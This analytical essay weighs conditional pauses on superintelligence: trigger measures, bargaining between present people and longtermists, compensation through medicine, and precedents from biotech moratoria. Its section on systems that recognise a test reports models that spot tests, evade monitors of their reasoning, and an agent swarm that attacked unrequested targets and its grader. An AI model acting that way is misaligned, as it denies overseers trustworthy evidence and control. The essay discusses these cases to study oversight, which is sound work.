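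Perplexity is an exact measure, but it covers only the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on the Japanese site oaoage, reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

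According to the same summary, Kaplan also worries that developers could shift the figure by choosing different training methods or evaluation formats, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). That lowers their perplexity per piece, so comparing those figures directly would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

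Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a temporary limit would still be good, though other ways of slowing development would be better. They point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. Even so, they consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is a number.

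Tests of what models can do measure the danger more directly, but they go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a test whose hardest tasks were just beyond today's models would need tasks about ten times as long a year later to stay just beyond the newest models. A treaty that named specific tests would need a way to replace them, which would give control of the pause to whoever chose the new tests.

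### Systems that recognise a test

A more basic problem is that a dangerous system may behave well because it knows people are testing it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Pachocki expects this awareness of testing to increase.

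In the example of the optimist and the pessimist, the dangerous type passed only 20% of its tests. If it instead recognised most tests as tests and passed 90%, three passes in a row would raise the pessimist's confidence that the system is safe from 30% to 34%, rather than to 98%. Reaching 98% would take 88 passes in a row, and even the safer type, which fails one test in twenty, would achieve that only about once in a hundred attempts. If the dangerous type passed every test, three passes would slightly lower the pessimist's confidence, because a perfect record would be more typical of the dangerous type.

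Failures also become much weaker evidence. If the dangerous type fails 10% of its tests and the safer type 5%, two failures in a row raise the optimist's confidence that the system is dangerous from 10% to only 31%. The two would therefore keep disagreeing, and each would have a respectable reason to dismiss unwelcome results.

Bad behaviour outside planned tests is harder to explain away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his essays on pacing, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

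A single incident like this can justify starting a pause by showing that a system is dangerous, but a year without attacks is weak evidence for ending one, because the system might be waiting for a better opportunity. To end a pause, people would probably need evidence that doesn't rely on the system's behaviour, such as a reliable reading of its goals from its internal workings. Pachocki's milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, is a step in that direction.

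### Judges with a stake

The test in the pessimist's example can be unreliable even if the judge doesn't lie. If a company overlooks half of all failures, the dangerous type appears to pass 60% of its tests, and three passes raise the pessimist's confidence to only 65% instead of 98%.

A company that judges its own models can also change its rules for pausing. Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei now writes that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would then decide when the pause began and, presumably, when it ended.

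Even a careful company may lack good evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision to release that model under its existing safeguards, but argues that the process behind the decision is breaking down and may not lead to the right choice for a stronger model.

Outside judges would help if they could see enough of the evidence. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do at some banks, and Anthropic has begun to allow this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the extent and limits of such access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so that competitors could not use it. The reason is understandable, but the redactions leave outsiders with too little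 evidence to check the conclusions.

Rivals have their own reasons to distrust such a process. Under the common limits, a company that stopped first would lose its lead if a competitor's measurements were too lenient. Most governments are poorly placed to check those measurements. According to Basu's summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the terms of the White House accord with AI companies leave the companies to police themselves.

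A public official would have a different bias, toward delay. Approving a launch that went wrong would cause the worst disaster in history, whereas if she delayed a safe one, millions of people would die of ordinary diseases and few of their families would blame her. A person-affecting negotiator could reasonably refuse to let such an official decide when the pause ends.

### Who has to prove what?

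The evidence will often be inconclusive, so a conditional pause needs a default, and the choice of default can matter more than the condition. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would prohibit development until it is shown to be safe, while most company frameworks allow development until it is shown to be dangerous. If all the tests were uninformative, the first rule would ban development permanently and the second would let it proceed without delay.

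Häggström argues for the first default by comparing Amodei to someone driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who has to stop because slowing down is not enough. This is persuasive if everyone in the car can safely wait for the fog to lift. But an 80-year-old passenger who needs a hospital on the other side would want to know how long that might take.

A condition that nobody can meet is also bad for longtermists. Suppose a proposed deal would end the pause after ten years if researchers meet a condition, and would otherwise make the pause permanent. Without a deal, a coin toss decides between the two sides' ideal dates. In the standard example, people alive today should accept the deal only if they are at least 88% sure that researchers will meet the condition. Longtermists should be at least 96% sure, because a permanent ban loses the whole future in Binder's model. If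 a ban kept half of long-run value, the longtermists' threshold would fall to about 92%.

A final date would protect both sides from an endless pause, but evidence of danger could not extend the pause past that date. With a limit of 15 years, the dangerous system in the two-type example would launch at a risk of about 16%, regardless of the test results. Someone who counts only people alive today might accept that risk, but a longtermist would not.

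The negotiators could instead agree on a default launch date, such as ten years from now. Strong evidence of safety would bring the launch forward, and strong evidence of danger would push it back. Each side would have to prove its case only if it wanted to move the date, and worthless tests would leave the date unchanged. Both sides would also have a reason to fund better tests, as long as each expected the results to favor it.

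## What else could present people be offered in exchange for delay?

If the alternative to a deal is an immediate launch, people alive today should refuse any delay longer than about 16 months in the standard example, unless longtermists offer them something in return. Each of them would lose 97 expected years of life from a ten-year delay. Better medicine is the most promising way to make up that loss, because people who are less likely to die while they wait have less reason to hurry. If the death rate fell from 2.5% to 1.6% a year as soon as the delay began, they would lose nothing by waiting ten years. Longtermists could also offer money, or a chance of revival for people who die during the wait.

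### Trade between people with different values

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes deals that are possible only because the parties' moral views differ. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither has changed the other's mind, but both think the deal makes the world better. Ord also counts trades in which only one side has a moral motive, as when Victoria pays a stranger to give up meat. Paying an 80-year-old to accept a later launch would be a trade of this kind.

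When two people can't both get their way on the main issue, Ord suggests a side payment, in which one of them gives way and receives something they value more than what they gave up. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) says such trades work well if the parties want different things, or want them at different times. For example, one group may want goods soon, to benefit people now alive, while another doesn't mind when it gets them. Trades work badly if both parties want all the same resources for incompatible purposes.

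Better health is a good thing to offer present people by this standard. Longtermists lose nothing if an 80-year-old lives to 95, and they gain if she stops pressing for an early launch.

### How much time would better medicine buy?

The table shows the person-affecting date at lower death rates, using the same formula and keeping the 20% initial risk and 10% safety progress. The calculation assumes that the death rate falls immediately and stays down until the launch.

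| Cut in the death rate | Best delay, starting from 2.5% a year | Best delay, starting from 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 8.6 years |
| 10% | 1.5 years | 9.6 years |
| 50% | 6.6 years | 15.6 years |
| 90% | 23.6 years | 41 years |

Curing a single disease would extend the best delay much less than slowing ageing would. Cancer causes about one death in six worldwide, so even if everyone could be cured of it tomorrow, the death rate would fall by a sixth at most. The best delay would grow from 8 months to a little over two years. The gain is limited because someone cured of cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old's heart.

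In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an extreme case in which everyone's yearly chance of dying drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400, on the day a launch-ready system exists. The next table compares the best pauses after that day, using his discounted, risk-averse measure and his schedules with 5% ordinary safety progress.

| Years until the system exists | Risk today | Ordinary death rate, 3% discounting | Very low death rate, 3% discounting | Very low death rate, 1.5% discounting |
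|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 0 | 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 0 | 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 10 | 20% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 50% | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 80% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 10.7 years |

At 3% discounting, the pauses get longer in most cases but usually stay under seven years. Bostrom says they stay short because most of the safety gains come soon after the system exists, and because people who discount the future want the better life after the launch to start soon. The pauses in the last column are much longer, but part of the difference from the ordinary case comes from the lower discount rate.

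In a comment on the paper, Bostrom thought that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favor "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development". Medicine can provide only individual safety. Collective safety means protection from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and social collapse, which could kill many living people even if humanity later recovered. Longtermists already want that protection, so funding it is hardly a concession. Lowering the risk from other disasters would also make their own ideal date later, whereas medicine delays only the person-affecting date, which is earlier, and so brings the two dates closer.

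### Research on ageing

The prospect of a treatment can change the best launch date before anyone has taken it. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, because five years at today's death rate and 45 at a tenth of it carry about the same risk of dying as nine and a half years at today's rate.

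Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, argues that one way to reduce the danger from AI is to pay for experiments on rejuvenating middle-aged mice, which he thinks have a good chance of showing large gains in healthy life. He works part-time for LEVF, the organisation behind the experiments, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is sound as far as it goes, because good results in mice might make people expect a human treatment and feel less need to gamble on AI.

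Human trials take much longer. The planned TAME trial would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years to see whether metformin, an old diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age. Its organisers spent years looking for funding, which a longtermist donor could help provide. But even a clear success would show only that a cheap pill delays some diseases. Such a pill could reach billions of people, whereas Bostrom warns that expensive treatments would have trouble making a difference worldwide. He also notes that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far.

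One reader complained that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely a life-extension breakthrough is without superintelligence. His paper treats such a breakthrough as a possibility and works out the consequences. Another reader pointed to the tables on falling mortality, but the critic replied that these show what would follow from a breakthrough and don't estimate its probability. Bostrom commented on the question and apologised for having no numerical estimate.

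The complaint is fair, though its importance depends on when the breakthrough might come. Suppose everyone knows that medicine will cut the death rate by 90% on some future date. In the standard example, the best launch date moves from 8 months away to almost 24 years away if the cut comes within about seven years. If it comes later, too many people die before it arrives, and the early launch is best again. With a death rate of 1% a year, waiting is justified even if the breakthrough is up to 17 years away. Without much more capable AI, a 90% cut within seven years seems very unlikely, but I'm much less confident that a cut within 17 years is unlikely.

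### Preserving the brain

Brain preservation is an option for people who die before any treatment arrives. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians pump a chemical fixative through the blood vessels to preserve the brain's structure, then store the brain at a very low temperature. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving a whole pig brain this way. Nobody can currently revive a brain preserved this way, but advocates hope that future technology could repair it, or scan it and run the mind on a computer. Some people would not regard the scanned version as the same person.

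The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that preservation would ease the pressure to rush towards superintelligence, because dying people would have another way to reach future medicine. According to a summary by the Cryonics Society, he cites surveys in which neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40% that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain, and doctors gave a median of 25% for eventual revival. These figures are opinions about technology that doesn't exist yet, but they help show what such a chance would be worth.

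If everyone who died during the wait were preserved and had a 25% chance of revival after a successful launch, the best delay in the standard example would grow from 8 months to 3.2 years. With a ten-year delay, each living person would lose 25 expected years instead of 97, and if the chance of revival were about one in three, they would lose none. Preservation would also give the dying less reason to want an early launch. A preserved person no longer ages, so the only risk she faces from further delay is that her storage fails, whereas a reckless launch would kill her along with everyone else.

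These results assume that everyone takes part. If only one dying person in ten did, the best delay would be 11 months. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods have been good enough for decades, yet almost nobody uses them. He blames social obstacles and the prospect of waking up cut off from one's former life.

A commenter argued that the case for gambling on superintelligence is an even stronger case for cryonics. On Bostrom's figures, any chance above 3% of living 1,400 years is worth giving up 40 years of life. Cryonics might offer a 25% chance without requiring people to give up any of those 40 years. People who still turn it down may doubt that it works, or they may want extra centuries much less than the model assumes. The second explanation would also weaken the person-affecting case for haste.

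Cost could be another obstacle. A commenter on *A case for developing aldehyde stabilized cryopreservation* guessed that keeping one brain would cost at least $1,000 a year. At that rate, preserving all 62 million people who die in a year would cost $62 billion in the first year and $620 billion in the tenth, when 620 million brains would be in storage. The guess is rough, and storage on that scale would probably be cheaper per brain, but only governments could pay for a program of that size.

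### Medical AI that the pause leaves alone

A pause on superintelligence need not stop all work on AI. In *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, natezsharpe proposes pausing frontier development and moving the investment into defensive systems and "tool AI", which is built for particular jobs. One reader of Bostrom's paper likewise said that people face a false choice between building superintelligence and giving up hope of great medical progress.

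Narrow systems can already help to design drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the biological target for rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98 ml more air on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. This result is promising, but it comes from a small, short trial and is a very long way from halving the world's death rate.

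More intelligence might not remove the main bottleneck in medicine. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach the whole world. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, who had considered the question while his wife was dying, made a similar point. He expected hundreds of millions of AI researchers to speed up medicine greatly, but with diminishing returns, because progress is often limited by something other than the number of researchers. He still favored caution, even if people like his wife would not benefit.

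Slow clinical trials count against early launch as well as against narrow AI. If trials delay every new drug for years, they will also delay many of the drugs that a superintelligence designs, and some of the people an immediate launch was meant to save will die anyway. During a pause, people could at least work on making trials faster.

Whether an exemption is safe depends on how governments define it. If they exempt any project with a medical purpose, a company could train a general system, call it a medical researcher and continue as before. A better rule would limit what exempt systems can do, for example by exempting only models that predict how molecules behave and cannot write software or act on the internet. Such models could not take over the world by themselves. People could still use them to design biological weapons, though, so laboratories would need to control access to them.

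The strictest version gives up some of the benefit. A general system that could read the whole medical literature, plan experiments and learn from the results would probably find more cures than a molecule predictor, but a pause is meant to limit the same abilities that would make it a good scientist. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing general models, since that requires no new frontier training. I expect this to be a useful concession, worth perhaps a few years of delay, but it would not replace the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model.

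### Money and a share of the benefits

In the life-years model, extra income lengthens the best delay surprisingly little. If it made life twice as good during the wait, the best delay in the standard example would grow from 8 months to just under a year. Extra income has a larger effect for people who discount the future. At a 3% discount rate, making life 10% better during the wait lengthens the best delay from 2.6 years to 3.9, but this gain disappears if life after the launch would be twice as good as life now.

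Private donors could not pay people much. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give around $50 billion a year in total, or about $6 for each person alive. A government could raise more by taxing AI already in use, and could pay everyone a dividend for each year of the pause. Shares in AI companies would be a worse choice if an early launch made them pay off sooner, because shareholders would then have a reason to push for one.

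Money achieves more when it is spent on preventing deaths. Nearly five million children die before the age of five each year, about 8% of all deaths, and many of them die from causes that existing medicine can prevent or treat. In the model, anyone who dies before the launch misses the same long life, so saving a child from malaria reduces the loss from delay as much as preventing a heart attack does, and is usually far cheaper.

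The most valuable financial offer may be a guarantee of treatment after the launch, since many people have reason to doubt that they would get it. Suppose a woman expects only a 50% chance of treatment after a successful immediate launch, and 40 more years of life without treatment. An immediate launch is then worth 576 expected years to her, while a ten-year delay with guaranteed treatment is worth 1,023. She should prefer the delay even if an immediate launch offered her a 90% chance of treatment.

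Such a guarantee could reach everyone alive at the launch, and a successful launch might make it cheap. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the people who decide society's direction could become millions or even billions of times richer than people are today, so treating eight billion patients might take only a tiny fraction of their wealth. Longtermists would give up almost nothing by agreeing to the guarantee.

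### Would the two sides keep their promises?

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade, and he divides it into two problems. The first is knowing whether the other side is keeping its word. Victoria and Paul ask each other once a year how they are getting on, and either can end the deal at any time. Countries could similarly release health funds each year after inspectors confirmed that the pause was holding. Repeating the exchange gives each side a reason to cooperate as long as it expects more rounds.

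A launch ends the rounds of payment, so a developer who is about to launch may not care about losing next year's. Ord suggests that parties could each deposit money that they would lose by breaking the deal, but a developer who expects superintelligence to bring enormous wealth has little reason to fear losing a deposit. If the launch goes badly, nobody will be left to collect it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that superintelligence could make contracts practically unbreakable, but those contracts wouldn't be available to people still negotiating over whether to build it.

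The second problem is knowing what the other side would have done without the deal. A government might offer ageing research that it already planned to fund, and a company might accept payment for a delay caused by a shortage of chips. Ord thinks this is easiest to judge over short periods and between people who know each other well, but a ten-year agreement between states and companies meets neither condition. Payment can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat hoping others will pay him to stop. If governments paid AI companies to wait, new companies might start racing to qualify for the payments.

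The timing of payment therefore matters. If longtermists pay cash at the start, the other side can spend it and launch anyway. If they promise treatment after the launch, living people have to wait and hope that whoever controls the superintelligence keeps the promise.

Medicine that arrives during the delay depends much less on trust. Once the death rate has halved, people who count only the living want to wait 6.6 years instead of 8 months, whether or not they feel bound by the agreement. Longtermists could therefore fund such medicine even without a signed deal. The research might still fail, though, and a developer who cared mainly about profit or power could launch anyway.

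## Would the agreement last as the population changes?

The population that agrees to a ten-year delay will have partly changed by the time the delay ends. About 130 million babies are born each year and 62 million people die, so more than a billion people who had no part in the deal will be alive on the agreed date. A person-affecting planner who reconsidered every year would still launch at roughly the planned time, but a bargain is less stable. In the standard example, the two sides settle on 10.6 years if the alternative to agreement is a coin toss between their ideal dates. If they bargain again in the same way when that date arrives, they will add another 6.3 years.

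### Why the launch date does not keep receding

Planners who recalculated the launch date every year would still launch, though a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared they never would. The risk keeps falling towards 18.6%, the launch threshold under the person-affecting rule. With a 50% initial risk, for example, the wait is 9.4 years today and will be 8.4 years a year from now. The launch date stays the same as long as death rates and the speed of safety progress do not change.

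With realistic death rates, births delay the launch slightly. As today's population ages, about 1% of it will die each year over the next decade, so a planner who counted only people alive today would launch after about nine years. By then, many children will have been born, and children rarely die. If the death rate of the whole population were still 0.8% a year, a planner who counted everyone alive at the time would wait until about year 11.

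Calvo and Obstfeld (1985), in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, found a similar problem in public finance. Their planner measures the welfare of living people from today and that of future people from birth. Once the future people are born, the planner wants to change its plan for them. Measuring everyone's welfare from birth removes the problem. A person-affecting planner treats the two groups even more differently, giving people no weight before they are born and full weight afterwards. In this case, the planner delays the launch by about two extra years and then goes ahead.

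### What could keep moving the date

Medical progress can lower the acceptable risk while people wait. If a treatment cut the death rate by 90% just as the eight months in the standard example were ending, the best launch date would move another 23 years away. If the death rate instead fell by 12% every year, and planners always assumed that the current rate would last, the acceptable risk would fall faster than the actual risk and they would never launch. That decline is far faster than medicine has achieved over any long period, and it would greatly benefit the people living through it.

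A second possibility is that young people always make the decision. At American death rates, a 20-year-old who cares only about living longer wants to wait 23 years, by which time the risk is 1.8%. The 20-year-olds of that time would want to wait roughly another ten years, and the next group about five more. These delays also end, but only after about 40 years, when the risk is around 0.3%. That is later than the longtermist's ideal, because a launch can do little to lower a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying that year.

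Bostrom writes in a footnote that if the people with influence over the launch are never very old or very sick, each group may have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about cases where a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion controls the launch date.

Stalled safety work can produce the endless wait that the reader feared. Suppose planners expect 10% progress each year and get none. They wait eight months, find the risk still at 20%, and keep adding another eight months because they still expect progress. If they accepted that progress had stopped, the person-affecting calculation would favor launching at once, because further waiting would not reduce the risk.

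The same footnote discusses people who discount the next few moments very steeply and the distant future much less. Bostrom gives the example of someone who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% per minute to explain this. People could balk at a launch in the same way. After ten years of waiting in the standard example, one more day of delay shortens each living person's expected life by about three weeks, nearly all of it far in the future. Many people would give up three weeks of a 1,400-year life to avoid a 7% chance of dying today. If they made that choice every day for ten years, they would lose about 230 expected years.

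### What happens when the two sides bargain again

The next table is this reference's own illustration of what happens if the two sides reopen their agreement after 10.6 years, when the risk is 6.5%. It uses the Nash solution with equal weights and assumes that the people then alive have an average of 40 years left to live.

| If the new talks fail | Further delay | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate launch | None | 10.6 years |
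| Permanent ban | None | 10.6 years |
| Coin toss between the two sides' new ideal dates | 6.3 years | 16.9 years |
| The pause continues until the longtermist's ideal date | 18.4 years | 29 years |

By this time, living people want to launch immediately and the longtermist wants to wait another 18.4 years. A new coin toss between those dates would give the longtermist an even chance of getting the full 18.4 years, so living people have to offer part of that wait to avoid the toss. A third round of bargaining would add 4.3 years and a fourth 2.9. If the two sides reopened the deal each time it expired, the total delay would approach the 29 years the longtermist wanted at the start.

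Living people should consider the chance of a reopening before they sign. The original deal gives each of them 1,013 expected years, compared with 906 from the coin toss. A single reopening would lower that to about 900, slightly less than the coin toss. If they expect any reopening to lead all the way to 29 years, they should sign only if they think the chance of a reopening is below about one in three.

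Some agreements are more stable. If the alternative is always a permanent ban, the two sides first agree to a delay of 5.8 years, and bargaining again at that point adds no further delay. A ban would still leave each survivor with 40 years of life, so both sides compare launch dates just as they did before. An agreement is also stable if the alternative is immediate launch. The coin toss is the fairest starting point for one person weighing two moral views, but it is a poor one for an agreement that later governments can reopen.

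With a death rate of 1% a year, the coin-toss deal is for about 17 years, and the first reopening adds about four and a half more. The problem is smaller but remains.

### Why later decision-makers reject earlier plans

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a person's best plan today is generally one they will later abandon, even if nothing unexpected happens, unless they discount the future at a constant rate. Strotz distinguished preferences that depend on how far away a pleasure is, which change as time passes, from preferences that depend on its calendar date, which do not. For example, a glass of champagne next September might matter more as September approaches, or it might matter because it falls on a birthday.

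People who foresee the problem can bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan that their later selves will follow. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak applied similar reasoning to generations in 1968. In their model, each generation cares somewhat more about itself than about later ones, so it saves less than its parents would have wanted, and the parents have to allow for this.

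Groups can have this problem even if every member is consistent. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose whichever option has the higher total value to them both. Each day of delay reduces a benefit to 50% of its value for Constantine and 80% for Patience. Ten units today are worth 20 to the couple and 15 units tomorrow are worth 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15, but when the day comes they take the ten.

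Jackson and Yariv prove that this inconsistency extends beyond adding up benefits. If members discount the future differently, any method of combining their preferences will be inconsistent over time unless it follows one member alone or sometimes overrules a unanimous group. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also contains this result.

The two moral views also discount the future differently. Each year of waiting reduces a launch's value by 2.5% on the person-affecting view and by only 0.1% on the longtermist view. A planner who is equally confident in both views and weighs them on the structural scale plans to launch after 10.6 years, but she launches after about 9.25 years if she continually reconsiders with the same weights. When she made the plan, she knew that 23% of the people then alive would be dead by the launch, so she gave less weight to their interest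 in the choice at that date. As the date approaches, she counts everyone alive in full, including people born after she made the plan.

She therefore launches earlier than her original plan called for, whereas reopening the coin toss leads to a launch that is too late. Both changes come from redoing the calculation for a new population.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can be consistent if its members' weights change over time. For the couple, this means reducing Constantine's weight relative to Patience's each day. The planner would have to reduce the weight of the person-affecting view relative to the longtermist view by about 2.5% a year. In effect, she would count only the survivors of the population alive when she made the plan. That keeps the date at 10.6 years, but it is hard to defend on a view that counts everyone who exists, because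 after ten years it would ignore every child under ten.

Millner and Heal illustrate the case for consistency with twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and receive equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who starts afresh gives Ada some of Bertha's savings to make their shares equal again. Most people would think this unfair. Longtermists who reopen the agreement on the pause would be in Ada's position, because they have already had ten years of safety work, while living people are still waiting for the launch they were promised in return.

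The comparison is weaker when the people have changed. In a second example, a country finds a large oil deposit and each generation decides how much to extract. Millner and Heal think each generation will probably apply its own views, because earlier and later generations have no say. A ten-year pause falls between the two cases. Most of the people who made the deal will still be alive, but many ministers will have left office, and a new parliament may not regard its predecessor's promise as its own.

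### Rules for ending a pause

An expiry date changes what happens if the new talks fail. If the pause ends unless governments renew it, developers are free to launch when talks break down, and living people have no reason to accept more delay than they want. If the pause continues until governments agree to end it, the longtermist side can insist on the full 29 years. In the standard example, the choice between these two rules could change the length of the delay by 18 years.

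Requiring a supermajority for renewal would give living people further protection, though possibly less than its supporters expect. Suppose everyone votes only to maximise their own expected years, and faces American death rates. At year ten, when the risk is 7%, everyone under about 60 would gain from waiting longer. Roughly four fifths of the world's adults are under 60, so even a two-thirds rule would let the pause continue. By year 20, with the risk at 2.4%, only people under their mid-forties would gain. They make up somewhat more than half of adults, enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds. The standard example doesn't show this support because it assumes the same high death rate for everyone.

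The pause could also end automatically when the system passes agreed tests, so that no later parliament has to vote for a frightening launch. This would help people who balk at the last moment, but whoever updates the tests could extend the pause without a vote by making them harder. An automatic ending therefore works best with an expiry date as well.

The two sides could also use escrow, in which a third party holds money until certain conditions are met. Longtermist donors might deposit a large sum that would be returned to them if the pause ended on time and would pay for health care if governments extended it. A deposit would deter an extension better than an early launch, because money would still matter in the ordinary economy that continued after an extension. But a later government would decide whether to extend the pause, and the donors would lose the money. To deter that government,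 the deposit would have to be the government's own money, and the government could repeal the law that created the deposit.

A more modest approach is to make shorter promises that overlap. Clymo and Lanteri (2019) study governments that can commit to tax and spending plans only for a limited time. In one of their models, committing one year ahead recovers about a third of the welfare lost when a government cannot commit at all, and committing three years ahead recovers about two thirds. A pause could work similarly if each government fixed the rules for the next three years before the previous commitment ended. The percentages do not apply to AI, since a government sets taxes every year but can launch superintelligence only once. Overlapping promises would still keep all the terms from coming up for renegotiation at the same time.

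### A pause that ends too soon or never ends

Longtermists have reason to fear that the deal will collapse early. In year five of the standard example, launching immediately would be worth 1,235 expected years to each living person, while waiting for the agreed date would be worth 1,143. Anyone acting only for living people would therefore want to break the agreement, and a developer seeking profit or a government seeking power would have further reasons to do so. If the pause collapsed in year three, the risk at launch would be 14.6%. Longtermists should prefer the coin toss if the chance of a collapse in year three is more than about 50%.

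Enforcement will probably also get harder over time. Barnett pointed out in 2023 that the price of computing has halved every two to three years for decades. Even if a ban on hardware production made chips eleven times as expensive, continued progress could bring the price back down within about a decade. Better algorithms would shorten that period, and small groups can develop them without large data centres.

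Barnett worries more that the pause would never end. In the same 2023 argument, he put the chance of an open-ended restriction delaying advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%. Governments might pass such a ban openly, set safety standards that nobody can meet, or extend a temporary ban, as Germany did with its three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011. People who feared for their jobs could keep the pause going after its original supporters wanted it to end.

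He also thinks a long pause could become more frightening to end, because governments that feared a sudden jump in AI capabilities might wait longer, which would make the eventual jump larger. For example, suppose this effect adds one percentage point to the risk at launch for each year of the pause, while safety work still removes a tenth of what remains of the original 20% each year. The total risk falls to about 16.6% after seven years and then starts to rise. Both sides should want to launch by then, but a rule that required the risk to fall to 6.5% would never permit it.

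The estimate of 10% to 50% is very uncertain, and Barnett's definition includes restrictions that eventually end. But about a 4% chance of a truly permanent ban is enough to make longtermists prefer the coin toss to the 10.6-year deal. Accelerationists and longtermists therefore both have reason to want a reliable way to end the pause.

The two sides may find it harder to agree on who should enforce the pause. Barnett argues that stopping AI everywhere for several decades would probably require something close to a world government with intrusive surveillance. One commenter replied that states would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting that. If the commenter is right, a permanent pause is unlikely, but longtermists have more reason to fear an early collapse. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is the kind most likely to become permanent, because AI development could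 not continue elsewhere. A treaty that any major power could leave at six months' notice would reassure people who fear a permanent ban, but it would guarantee longtermists only six months of delay at a time.

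## What do time-limited moratoria in biotechnology show?

In October 2001, New Zealand stopped considering most applications to release genetically modified organisms. The two-year restriction ended on the day the law specified. In 2005, Switzerland banned the growing of genetically modified crops for five years, and it has since extended the ban to a total of 25 years.

Biologists and governments have tried several other pauses since 1974, and the table compares seven of them. These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, and people tend to remember the pauses that caused an argument, so the share that ended on time is weak evidence about whether an AI pause would end on time.

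| Pause | Who agreed | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it | What people learned meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists, voluntarily | No end date, but a review in early 1975 | 7 months for most work | A conference that set safety conditions | How to contain the bacteria |
| Releasing modified organisms, New Zealand, 2001 | Parliament | 2 years | 2 years | An expiry date in the law | How to regulate releases |
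| H5N1 flu transmission, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | 60 days | About a year | The researchers, after safety reviews | Which precautions each government wanted |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | US government | Until a new policy was ready | 3 years 2 months | A new system for reviewing proposals | How to screen risky proposals |
| Growing modified crops, Switzerland, 2005 | Voters | 5 years | 21 years so far | Nothing yet | Swiss research found no special harm |
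| Heritable genome editing, 2019 | No states jointly, though many ban it | About 5 years, then 10 | No joint pause began | Does not apply | Other treatments improved |
| Mirror life, 2024 | No formal agreement, but scientists hold back | None | 2 years so far | Nothing yet | A possible way to detect it |

### The first pause ended before anyone knew the risk

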